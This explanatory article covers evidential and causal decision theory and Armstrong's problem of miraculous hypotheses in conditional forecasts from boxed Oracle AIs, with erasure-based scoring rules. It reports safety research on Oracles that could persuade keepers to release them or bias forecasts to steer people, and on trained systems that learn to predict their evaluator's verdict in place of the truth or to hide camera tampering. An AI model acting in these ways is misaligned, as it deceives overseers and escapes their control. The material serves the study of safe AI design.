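# Evidential decision theory and the problem of miraculous hypotheses

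## Background: learning that something happened and making it happen

The problem of miraculous hypotheses arises in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. It occurs when someone estimates how well things will go given the news that an event has happened, then uses that estimate to decide whether to bring the event about. In the original case, a random process produces a long string of bits, and an AI system estimates how good the world will be given that one particular string came out. Chance is so unlikely to produce that exact string that seeing it could be evidence for a stranger explanation, such as an unknown agent who fixed the string and perhaps also wishes people well. The estimate is then correctly high, but it may be worthless as advice, because a person who types the same string on purpose learns nothing about any such agent. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher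 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, stated the problem in March 2016 in a post on an online forum for AI safety research. He called the stranger explanations "miraculous hypotheses" and included mistaken physics and a simulated universe among them.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability one should give to A on learning that B is true. The standard definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), is

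P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which makes sense only where P(B) is above zero. The same idea extends from events to quantities. Let u, the utility, measure how good the outcome is on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditional expectation E(u | B) is then the average of u over all the ways things might turn out, with each weighted by its probability given B.

Bayes' rule follows in two steps. Take two rival hypotheses, H and H′, and a piece of evidence D. Write out P(H | D) and P(H′ | D) from the definition, and divide one by the other. P(D) cancels, which leaves the odds form of the rule:

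P(H | D) / P(H′ | D) = [P(H) / P(H′)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | H′)].

The odds of H against H′ after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence given H divided by its probability given H′.

Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins, of which 999 are fair and one has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. Before the tosses, the odds that it was the two-headed coin were 1 to 999. The two-headed coin is certain to give ten heads, while a fair coin does so with probability 1/1,024, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024 and the new odds are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. Ten more heads would multiply the odds by 1,024 again, to more than a thousand to one.

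This arithmetic doesn't refer to causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a similar coin whose bias is unknown. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although no toss influences another. If learning B raises the probability of A, then learning A also raises the probability of B, whether A causes B, B causes A, or neither causes the other.

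### Observing and intervening

The usual illustration is a case that philosophers call the smoking lesion. Wolfgang Schwarz recounts its origin in a textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. When it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers had far more cancer than non-smokers, tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking was innocent and that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the cancer. The idea was false. (Smoking does cause cancer, which is why some writers prefer to tell the story about a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats.) But suppose it were true, and take a population of 1,000 people in which the gene alone settles who gets cancer:

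| | Smoke | Do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Have the gene (all get cancer) | 400 | 100 |
| Lack the gene (none get cancer) | 100 | 400 |

Of the 500 smokers, 400 get cancer, so P(cancer | smokes) is 0.8. Of the 500 non-smokers, 100 get cancer, so P(cancer | does not smoke) is 0.2. An insurer who learns that a client smokes should use Bayes' rule to raise the estimate of the client's risk. The odds that the client has the gene start at even, and because carriers are four times as likely to smoke as non-carriers, they rise to 4 to 1.

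Now suppose that an outside authority compels all 1,000 people to smoke. The same 500 people carry the gene as before, and the same 500 get cancer. If the authority bans smoking instead, 500 still get cancer, so the risk is 0.5 either way. Smoking is bad news about a person's genes, but it does not cause cancer.

Ordinary conditional probability cannot express the authority's intervention, so the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that can. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013) compares reports from two people, one who observed that a barometer read x and one who set it to x by hand. Conditioning on "the barometer reads x" treats the reports alike, but only the observer's report is evidence about whether a storm is coming. Pearl therefore writes P(y | X = x) for the probability of y after observing that X is x, and P(y | do(X = x)) for its probability when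 something from outside holds X at x. The do-notation first appeared in a 1992 paper by Goldszmidt and Pearl.

To calculate with it, one first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The probability of a complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. In the smoking case,

P(gene, smoking, cancer) = P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene).

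An intervention on smoking overrides whatever normally decides who smokes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. To represent this, one erases the arrows that point into smoking from the graph and the factor P(smoking | gene) from the formula. The remaining product, P(gene) × P(cancer | gene), does not depend on smoking, so compelling people to smoke and forbidding them to smoke gave the same 500 cases. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of the general result that when two variables share a cause and neither affects the other, the distribution of one is the same whatever value an intervention forces on the other.

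Observing X and intervening to bring it about give the same probability for an outcome when the causes of X have no connection with the outcome except through X. A randomised drug trial is designed to meet this condition. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which might otherwise influence both who takes it and who recovers, no longer affect who takes it. In a well-run trial, the recovery rate among those who took the drug is therefore also the rate one would get by giving it to people.

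### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about which of the two sets of probabilities a person should use when deciding whether to smoke. Both camps hold that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by the expected utility conditional on learning that the option is taken. Its classical statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, from 1965. If the states S₁, S₂ and so on cover all the possibilities, Jeffrey's formula for the value of an option A is

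EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ).

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by the expected utility they would bring about, with whatever they cannot influence held fixed. Robert Stalnaker proposed a version in a letter of 1972 to David Lewis, and several others followed. In Lewis's own formula of 1981,

EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ),

each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend, or fail to depend, on what the agent does. One such hypothesis for the smoker is "I have the gene and will get cancer whatever I do". Brian Skyrms's version treats each K as a full description of the factors outside the agent's influence, and averages separately over the factors within it. The versions agree in ordinary cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. What matters most in the formula is an absence: the probability of K is not conditional on A.

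Do-notation makes the comparison easy to see. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write a for the action, e for what the agent then experiences, and s for a hidden state of the world that may influence both:

EDT uses P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a).

CDT uses P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s).

The lines differ only in the last factor. EDT treats the agent's own action as evidence about the hidden state, and CDT does not. Hitchcock (2016) traces this reading of CDT in terms of interventions to a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, and extends their proposal to stranger decisions, such as those involving crystal balls or time travellers.

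Schwarz assigns the smoking case utilities of 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for cancer without smoking. With the conditional probabilities above, EDT gives smoking a value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not smoking a value of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so it recommends not smoking. CDT puts the probability of the gene at 0.5 for both options, which gives smoking a value of −4 and not smoking a value of −5. Under CDT, smoking is exactly one unit better whatever the probability of the gene, because it adds the same small pleasure with or without cancer.

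Defenders of EDT dispute the 0.8 figure, at least for a person who is still deciding. If the gene leads to smoking by producing a felt desire to smoke, then anyone who notices the desire already has evidence of having the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence. For such a person, P(cancer | smokes) equals P(cancer | does not smoke), and EDT also ranks smoking higher. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence, the "tickle" being the desire. It works only if the agent can notice whatever links the hidden cause to the choice.

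Newcomb's problem divides the two theories most sharply. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds £1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. With 95 per cent confidence in the prediction, the expected value under EDT is £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking both. The predictor's accuracy only needs to exceed 50.05 per cent for EDT to favour one box with these sums. Under CDT, the choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, so taking both yields £1,000 more whether or not the million is there. People who take one box point out that people like them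 nearly always leave with a million. Their opponents answer that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise taking both, and that critics are right to say EDT favours good news at the expense of good results. Philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years without agreement.

### Putting the question to a boxed AI

In Armstrong's problem, an AI supplies the probabilities. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses a proposal for keeping a powerful AI safe by "boxing" it, so that it can affect the outside world only by answering questions over a single output channel. Such a system is usually called an Oracle. Even if the box is perfect, the AI can still influence the world through the people who read its answers and act on them. A forecast that a share will rise may lead investors to bid up its price, and a sufficiently capable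 system might choose its words to persuade its keepers to let it out.

Asking for a number is one way to limit that danger, provided the AI has a reason to report it honestly. Conditional expectations are especially attractive because they seem to let an AI give advice by forecasting, while people still make the decision. Let Y be a message from outside the AI, such as the name of a company to invest in or a genome to insert into a bacterium, and let y be one value the message could take. If the AI reports E(u | Y = y) for each candidate y, its users can compare the figures and act on the best, without asking the AI for a plan or trusting its explanation of why a plan is good.

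Researchers are still pursuing systems of this general kind. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a project at the research organisation LawZero to build an AI around an estimator of probabilities that has no goals of its own. They would like it to answer questions such as whether a given policy would decrease carbon emissions or whether a given action would harm people. The policy question can be read as asking how likely emissions are to fall given that a government adopts the policy, or how likely they are to fall if someone imposes it. Governments that adopt a carbon policy may tend to be ones whose emissions were already falling, so the first probability can be well above the second. Fornasiere and colleagues want their system to work with an explicit causal model, which the second reading requires. Armstrong's construction, set out in *true answers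 from ai*, yields the observational figure E(u | Y = y) by rewarding the AI only when a random event has erased its answer before anyone could read it.

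## How the AI is made to report a conditional expectation

In Armstrong's set-up, the boxed AI first commits to its answer, the output M. A random process may then erase M before any person sees it, which is the erasure event E. E is unlikely, so people nearly always get to read M, but when E occurs, the box must prevent anyone from working out what M was. A second random process, outside the AI, produces the message Y, a string of l bits. The designers give the AI a reward that is zero unless E occurs.

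The restriction on the reward removes the AI's motive to manipulate people. The expected reward of an output is the sum of the reward in each case multiplied by the probability of that case. Cases in which a person reads M add zero to this sum, whatever M contains, so the AI gains no reward by persuading its keepers to release it. In the remaining cases the random process has erased M, so M cannot influence anyone, and the AI can raise its reward only by making M a better forecast. Because the erasure is random and comes after the answer, the AI cannot tailor its answer to whether M will be read, and people who read M get the same forecast the AI would have given if M were erased.

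### Deriving the honest answer

Let M be a single number q between 0 and 1, and let I(E) equal 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. (E on its own is the erasure event, while E followed by a quantity in brackets is an expectation.) To learn what the AI expects u to be, Armstrong gives it the reward

I(E) × f(q, u), where f(q, u) = −q² + 2qu.

If Q is the AI's expectation of u in the cases where E occurs, then its expected reward for reporting q is P(E) × (−q² + 2qQ). The part in brackets equals Q² − (q − Q)², so it is largest only when q = Q. Reporting a number 0.1 too high or too low reduces it by 0.01. An honest answer earns P(E) × Q² on average.

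Erasing the forecast removes the AI's incentive to pick a forecast that changes people's behaviour. Suppose that u will average 0.5 if people hear either no forecast or a forecast of 0.5, but that a forecast of 0.9 would encourage them enough to raise u to 0.9. Either forecast would come true if people read it. An AI that earned f(q, u) in every case would get 0.81 for the forecast of 0.9 and only 0.25 for the forecast of 0.5, so it would choose 0.9. If the reward counts only after an erasure, nobody hears the forecast and u stays at 0.5. The forecast of 0.9 then earns −0.81 + 0.9 = 0.09, and the forecast of 0.5 still earns 0.25.

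Strictly, the AI reports E(u | E), the expectation of u given the event E that nobody reads its answer. This equals E(u) only if erasing the answer doesn't affect the outcome. The AI must also be unable to influence whether E occurs, or it could gain by making E more likely.

The same function f gives three other quantities. Let I(Y = y) be 1 if Y is the string y and 0 otherwise.

- For the probability P(Y = y), the reward is I(E) × f(q, I(Y = y)).
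- For the joint value E(u and Y = y), which counts u when Y = y and counts zero otherwise, the reward is I(E) × f(q, u × I(Y = y)).
- For the conditional expectation E(u | Y = y), the reward is I(E) × I(Y = y) × f(q, u).

The probability and joint-value rewards replace u inside f with a new quantity, and the derivation is otherwise the same. In the conditional reward, I(Y = y) is outside f, so the AI gets zero reward unless E occurs and Y = y. Its expected reward is P(E and Y = y) × (−q² + 2qQ), where Q is now the expectation of u given both events. P(E and Y = y) does not depend on q, so the best answer is again q = Q.

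The assumptions differ slightly between cases. The first reward in the list gives P(Y = y) only if E is independent of Y and M has no influence on Y. The joint value requires both conditions, and erasure must also make no difference to u. For the conditional expectation, E and Y may be correlated, because the correlation changes only the factor in front. However, E must carry no further information about u once Y = y is known. M must also have no influence on Y, because an AI that could make Y = y more likely by choosing a different q would have a reason to misreport the expectation.

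Finally, P(Y = y) must be above zero, which can be awkward in practice. Armstrong imagines an AI that wants to maximise u and assures its keepers that it has no wish to leave its box. They could let Y be a random bit that unlocks the box if it is 1, and ask for E(u | Y = 1). This expectation is defined only if Y has some chance of being 1, so the keepers must accept some chance that the box will unlock.

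The AI can answer all these questions in one message. Each number appears in its own term of the reward, so maximising the sum maximises each term. *True answers from ai* gives the combined reward in full. Users can check the answers by dividing the joint value by the probability, which should give the conditional expectation.

### Asking for the best message

Comparing the figures for every candidate y is practical only if there are few candidates. If Y is a genome or the text of an email, it would be more useful for the AI to name the best y as well as the expectation conditional on it.

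Suppose Y is a two-bit string, so it has four possible values. The string y1 has probability 0.6, and u averages 0.5 when Y = y1. The string y2 has probability 0.1, and u averages 0.9 when Y = y2. The other two strings have probability 0.15 each, and u is always 0 after either of them. The string with the highest E(u | Y = y) is therefore y2.

Armstrong's first method lets the AI choose both y and q under the reward for the joint value, P(Y = y) × E(u | Y = y). For any y, the AI's best q is the joint value of that y, which earns it P(E) times the square of the joint value. The AI will therefore name the string with the highest joint value. The joint value is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for y1 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for y2, so the AI names y1 because it is more likely, even though y2 has the higher conditional expectation of u.

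This method fails to find the worst string too. *true answers from ai* puts (1 − u) × I(Y = y) into f and claims that the AI will then name the string with the lowest joint value. In the example, the average of (1 − u) × I(Y = y) is 0.3 for y1, 0.01 for y2 and 0.15 for each of the others. The AI would therefore name y1 again, although y1 has the highest joint value of the four. Putting 1 − u × I(Y = y) into f instead would give the intended result.

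If the random process makes all 2^l strings equally likely, the joint value is the conditional expectation divided by 2^l, so both rank the strings in the same order and the difficulty disappears. For long strings, however, chance and miraculous hypotheses start to become comparably probable explanations of a given string.

Letting the AI name y under the reward for the conditional expectation doesn't solve the problem either. The AI gets no reward unless the string it named comes up, so its best expected reward is proportional to P(Y = y) × Q², where Q is now E(u | Y = y). This product is 0.15 for y1 and 0.081 for y2.

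Armstrong's repair is to raise the power of Q until it outweighs the probability. For any r above 1, let

f_r(q, u) = −(r − 1)q^r + r q^(r−1) u,

and give the AI the reward I(E) × I(Y = y) × f_r(q, u), where it chooses both y and q. For a fixed y, the expected reward is

P(E) × P(Y = y) × (−(r − 1)q^r + r q^(r−1) Q).

The derivative of the last factor with respect to q is r(r − 1) q^(r−2) (Q − q). This is positive when q < Q and negative when q > Q, so the honest answer, q = Q, is still best. Substituting it turns the last factor into −(r − 1)Q^r + rQ^r = Q^r. The best expected reward for naming y is therefore proportional to P(Y = y) × E(u | Y = y)^r, and setting r = 2 gives the original f.

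Both functions are what statisticians call proper scoring rules, which are rewards that a forecaster maximises by reporting the true expectation. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the general recipe. They start with any strictly convex function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, and reward the forecaster with g(q) + (u − q)g′(q), where g′ is the slope of g. The average reward is the height at Q of the tangent to the graph at q. A strictly convex graph lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the forecaster does best by reporting Q, which gives an average reward of g(Q). Choosing g(q) = q² gives f, and g(q) = q^r gives f_r.

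With the example's numbers, the best expected rewards are as follows, leaving out the common factor P(E).

| r | Naming y1: 0.6 × 0.5^r | Naming y2: 0.1 × 0.9^r | The AI names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1500 | 0.0810 | y1 |
| 3 | 0.0750 | 0.0729 | y1 |
| 4 | 0.0375 | 0.0656 | y2 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.0349 | y2 |

The switch comes where (0.9/0.5)^r equals 0.6/0.1, which is at r = ln 6 / ln 1.8, or about 3.05.

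Calculating that threshold requires the strings' probabilities and expectations, and the expectations are what people are trying to find out. *True answers from ai* concedes that nobody can know the right r ahead of time. Lowering y2's probability alone raises the threshold slowly. If that probability were one in a million, r would have to exceed about 22.6. Strings with nearly equal expectations are harder to separate. If y2 kept its probability of 0.1 but had an expectation of 0.51, r would have to exceed about 90.

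Armstrong suggests running the AI several times with different values of r, provided the runs are independent, and using whatever is known about the spread of the probabilities. This can work quite well if a nearly best string is good enough. Ranking strings by P × Q^r is the same as ranking them by P^(1/r) × Q, and P^(1/r) approaches 1 as r grows. If no string is more than six times as likely as another, then at r = 20 the string the AI names must have at least 91 per cent of the highest expectation, since 6^(−1/20) is about 0.914. However, a very large r makes all the rewards tiny. At r = 100, naming y2 earns less than three millionths of P(E), and an AI that optimised imperfectly might fail to find it. Armstrong also raises the possibility of defining a limiting reward as r goes to infinity, but he does not construct one.

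### Whose beliefs the answer reveals

One of the first readers of the proposal objected in a comment that much of it was already standard practice. In supervised learning, developers train a system to minimise a loss such as (q − u)², the squared distance between the forecast q and the outcome u, and the forecast that minimises this loss on average is the expectation of u. On this view, Armstrong had added the rule that developers should hide a learner's output while gathering training data if that output can influence what it predicts. The commenter added that the scheme gives access only to the beliefs of a learner trained for this objective, and that a more interesting achievement would be an agent that acted to maximise u and also honestly reported how much u it expected.

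Armstrong suggested two ways to get such an agent. Its designers could first give it u as its goal and later replace u with the forecasting reward, or they could make its goal from the beginning the sum of u and the forecasting reward for one particular future message. He expected the second agent to behave roughly like a maximiser of u, but with more interest in learning about u.

In his reply about the squared loss, Armstrong explained that he had built every reward so that u appears only to the first power, because the average of a square is not the square of an average. If u is equally likely to be 0 or 1, for example, E(u)² is 0.25 but E(u²) is 0.5. When the commenter asked again why −(q − u)² would not work, Armstrong agreed that it does, but "by coincidence". It expands to f(q, u) − u². The extra term is not linear in u, but it doesn't contain q, so an AI that can only choose q will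 choose the same q with either reward.

The two rewards give the AI different incentives once it can choose anything besides its answer. An honest answer earns Q² on average under f, and minus the variance of u under the squared loss. If the AI could influence u other than through its answer, f would give it a reason to make things go well, while the squared loss would give it a reason to make them predictable, even if they went badly. The squared loss would also affect which y the AI names. In the example, u is certain to be 0 after two of the four strings. The AI could name one of those, forecast 0 and lose nothing, so it would prefer them to y1 and y2 as long as any uncertainty about u remained after y1 and y2.

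So f is neutral about u only while the box holds. In a later post, *a most peculiar utility function*, Armstrong notes that before it answers, an AI with this reward in effect maximises the square of its future expectation of u. This also gives it a motive to gather information. If its estimate is now 0.5 and some research would move it to 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, doing the research would raise the average square from 0.25 to 0.29.

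### The counterfactual Oracle

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke used the erasure scheme to design a question-answering system, which they called a "counterfactual Oracle". If no erasure occurs, the operators shut the system down with zero reward and only then read its answer. If an erasure occurs, an automatic process keeps the answer hidden, waits until the correct answer is known, and rewards the system according to a proper scoring rule. They write the system's answer explicitly as an expectation given E, and they treat the scheme as safe only if the system cannot manipulate the automatic process.

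Their paper adds two practical limits. To get useful answers about whether a medical treatment works, the operators must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, or there will be no result to score the answer against. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question, because the first Oracle could foresee this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second Oracle's answer.

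An experiment in the paper shows how predictions can become wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, it earned 7.8 once people read the prediction. The network learned only from erased episodes, in which nobody saw the prediction. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the ones where people read the prediction. A prediction of 10.5 for the same company would have come true when read, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training did not push the network towards such predictions. Users therefore get an accurate prediction of what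 would happen if nobody saw it, and must judge for themselves how much seeing it changes the outcome.

Learning only from erased episodes is slow, and conditional questions make it much slower, because the system gets feedback only if E occurs and Y = y. If one run in a hundred is erased and Y is 20 random bits, this happens about once in 105 million runs for any given y. A trained system would have to answer nearly all such questions by generalising from other questions.

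### Whether training would produce an honest AI

Armstrong's derivations begin with an AI that already maximises the reward its designers wrote down. A separate problem is whether training can produce an AI that answers honestly, including where nobody can check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses this problem for a system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine while something terrible happens. The system may have information that reveals the tampering, and the problem is to train it to report that information.

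Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a precise form using causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for its utility. An evaluator compares the agent's answers with its own best guess and rewards agreement. An agent is honest, by their definition, if it always gives the answer it considers most probable, and it is robustly capable if it acts optimally however the circumstances change. They prove two results about this arrangement:

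- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. It becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer that the evaluator would believe.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents.

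The second proof compares an agent that aims to state the truth with one that aims to match the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, both give the same answers and earn the same reward, so feedback on their answers cannot distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, and this shows only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

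None of this contradicts the derivation from f. In an appendix, Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from the study of scoring rules, in which an agent has a fixed goal and its reward is designed to make honesty its best strategy. Armstrong's argument is of that kind. The best answer for an AI that maximises I(E) × I(Y = y) × f(q, u) is the conditional expectation, and no theorem about training can change that. The two accounts also differ on which answer the AI should give. If u can only be 0 or 1 and averages 0.9 after y2, the honest answer under Friedl and colleagues' definition is 1, the more probable value, whereas Armstrong's AI should report 0.9. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one could ask for an expected value instead, but would then need a different definition of honesty.

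Their result bears on any attempt to build Armstrong's AI by training it. The process that scores erased answers has to measure u. If its measurements are correct throughout training but could go wrong elsewhere, the rewards fit an AI that forecasts the measurement as well as they fit one that forecasts u. Erasure doesn't help with this, because hiding an answer from people doesn't make the measurement more reliable. It does protect against an AI that behaves well only when it expects a score, since the AI has to answer before anyone knows whether an erasure will occur. The theorem also doesn't make dishonesty inevitable when the scoring is perfect. It applies to methods that evaluate an agent purely by its behaviour and have no preference among equally capable agents, so it might not apply to a method that could inspect the system's internal workings.

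*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues in June 2026, sets out a newer version of LawZero's plan for an AI without goals. They contrast it with earlier work on Oracles, which tried to contain an already fully formed superintelligence. They would train the predictor inside the box from the start and never let the consequences of its published answers affect its training or the choice of its successors, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences about those consequences. This would remove the motive to manipulate at an earlier stage than Armstrong's erasure does. Friedl and colleagues write that their own results also cover non-agentic systems of this type, so a predictor with no preferences about what people do with its answers could still have learned to predict its evaluator instead of the truth.

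## Why a correct estimate can be about a miracle

Suppose training has gone perfectly and the AI reports exactly the conditional expectation it calculates. The random process accounts for nearly all of that expectation when y is short, but stranger explanations can account for most of it when y is long.

### The arithmetic of an 18-character message

Armstrong's example is the message "To be or not to be", which has 18 characters including spaces. ASCII uses seven bits per character, so the message is 126 bits long. A process that makes all 126-bit strings equally likely produces this one with probability 2^−126, or about 1.2 × 10^−38. Armstrong compares this with the probability that accepted physics is badly wrong, or that some alien or human can control Y by unknown means. To consider either possibility less likely than the message, a person would have to be surer of physics than 10^36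 to one.

Hardly anyone has grounds for such confidence. To justify a confidence of even 10^20 to one, someone who made one such judgement every second could be wrong only about once every three trillion years. A long record of regular experience supports far less confidence. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, supposed that the sun had risen every day for five thousand years, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise the next day. By this calculation, a random string of three characters is slightly less likely than a missed sunrise. Laplace added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands why the sun rises, but this extra confidence comes from trusting one's physics, which is in doubt here.

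The designers could avoid the problem by making the AI completely certain that nothing can interfere with Y. But Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, and zero times anything is zero, so no evidence could ever show such an AI that it was mistaken. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, points out that scientists don't treat their own laws this way. They spend much time and money looking for events that nobody has ever observed, such as the decay of a proton, which would make little sense if they gave those events a probability of zero.

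To find out how far a message should change the AI's mind, let ε be its prior probability for a particular sender hypothesis, on which something fixes the value of Y and also affects u. Let α be the probability that this sender, if it exists, would send exactly the string y. The chance hypothesis has a prior probability of almost 1 and gives y a probability of 2^−l. The odds form of Bayes' rule then gives

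P(sender | Y = y) / P(chance | Y = y) ≈ ε × α / 2^−l = ε × α × 2^l.

Suppose ε = 10^−20 and y* is a 126-bit string that the sender would choose with probability α = 10^−6. Since 2^126 is about 8.5 × 10^37, an AI that started with odds of 10^20 to one against the sender's existence should, on learning that Y = y*, have odds of about 850 billion to one in favor of it.

The odds pass 1 when 2^l reaches 10^26, at about 86 bits, or slightly more than 12 characters. They are 0.19 at 12 characters and about 25 at 13. Greater scepticism raises this threshold only slightly. Making ε a million times smaller adds 20 bits, or about three characters, and with ε = 10^−30 the odds at 126 bits would still be 85 to 1 in the sender's favour.

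The threshold is so insensitive because each bit of y* doubles the odds, as each head did for the two-headed coin. Earman describes the same effect for witnesses. If independent witnesses are each more likely to report a miracle when it has happened than when it hasn't, enough such reports will make the miracle probable, however small its nonzero prior probability.

A short message does little to raise the odds of the sender hypothesis. With five bits, 2^l is only 32, so the odds would be 3.2 × 10^−19 even if the sender were certain to choose y.

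### The objection from lotteries

An obvious objection is that every 126-bit string has a probability of 1.2 × 10^−38 under chance, and the process must produce one of them every time it runs. If such a small probability were evidence of a miracle, every run would provide such evidence.

Eighteenth-century philosophers had much the same argument about testimony. David Hume held that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event it reports. Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes's death, answered that people regularly and reasonably believe reports of very improbable events. In his example, as Earman retells it, a newspaper report that ticket 11,423 has won a lottery does not become proportionally less believable as the number of tickets grows, even though the reported event becomes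 less probable.

Suppose that the lottery has 100,000 tickets and the newspaper prints the wrong number one time in ten. The ticket's chance of winning is 1 in 100,000, which is far below the newspaper's error rate. But a mistaken newspaper could print any of 99,999 wrong numbers. If it has no tendency to favour any of them, the two ways in which it could come to print 11,423 have these probabilities:

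- The ticket won and the newspaper got it right: 1/100,000 × 9/10 = 9 in a million.
- Another ticket won and the newspaper printed 11,423 by mistake: 99,999/100,000 × 1/10 × 1/99,999 = 1 in a million.

The odds are 9 to 1 that the report is true, and they would be the same with a million tickets.

In Armstrong's problem, chance corresponds to the accurate report and the sender to the mistake. A sender with no favourite strings would choose each one with probability α = 2^−l. This cancels the factor 2^l in the formula, so the odds remain ε, as they were before the message appeared. A string of noise therefore gives the AI no reason to believe in a sender, even though chance was very unlikely to produce that particular string.

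Armstrong's comparison between 10^−38 and the probability of a miracle is therefore incomplete. Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, finds the same gap in Hume's maxim. In April 1967, BBC radio announced that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if one such announcement in 20 contained a mistake, listeners would have been right to believe this one, because a mistaken announcer would almost never have named that horse, jockey and fence. Millican therefore compares the probability of the event with the probability that this particular report would appear if the event had not happened. The corresponding comparison for Y is between 2^−l and ε × α, where ε × α is the probability that there is a sender and that it sends this exact string. For y*, these values are 1.2 × 10^−38 and 10^−26.

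Hume's original comparison does work when a mistake can take only one form. Millican imagines a genetic condition that affects one person in a million and a test that is wrong one time in a thousand. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. A mistaken test on a healthy patient can only come out positive, so the whole error rate counts against the result, whereas in the lottery it is spread over 99,999 tickets.

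McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that testifying to an improbable outcome can lower a witness's credibility, but not if the outcome is improbable only because it is so specific, such as a particular ticket winning a fair lottery.

Price conceded that the case changes when someone has a motive to deceive. Suppose the newspaper's owner holds ticket 11,423, and half of the newspaper's wrong reports name it. The probability of a false report naming this ticket is now about 1 in 20, against 9 in a million for a true one, so the odds are more than 5,000 to 1 that the report is false. The ticket is as likely to win as before, but a mistaken newspaper is now far more likely to name it. Similarly, y* is evidence for a sender because of the value of α.

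Few strings can have a high α, because a sender's probabilities for all the strings add up to at most 1. The sender is more probable than chance only if α exceeds 1/(ε × 2^l), and fewer than ε × 2^l strings can have an α that high. With ε = 10^−20, that is fewer than one string in 10^20, so a random process almost never produces misleading evidence this strong. But rather than picking strings at random, the AI's users ask about messages that interest them or have the AI search for the string with the highest expectation. Either method is likely to find strings that a sender would choose.

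### Which strings get a high α

Laplace imagined finding letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". He argued that chance is as likely to produce this arrangement as any other, and that if no language contained the word, nobody would suspect a particular cause. But because people use the word, it is far more probable that a person arranged the letters. He treated coin tosses similarly. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, close to the probability of drawing the number 475,813 from an urn containing a million numbers. The run of heads is evidence of a biased coin, which would often produce it, but drawing 475,813 is not evidence of any particular cause, because there is no reason to expect one to favour that number.

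One way to measure such regularity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a million times. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(l−c) programs are shorter than l − c bits, so fewer than one l-bit string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself.

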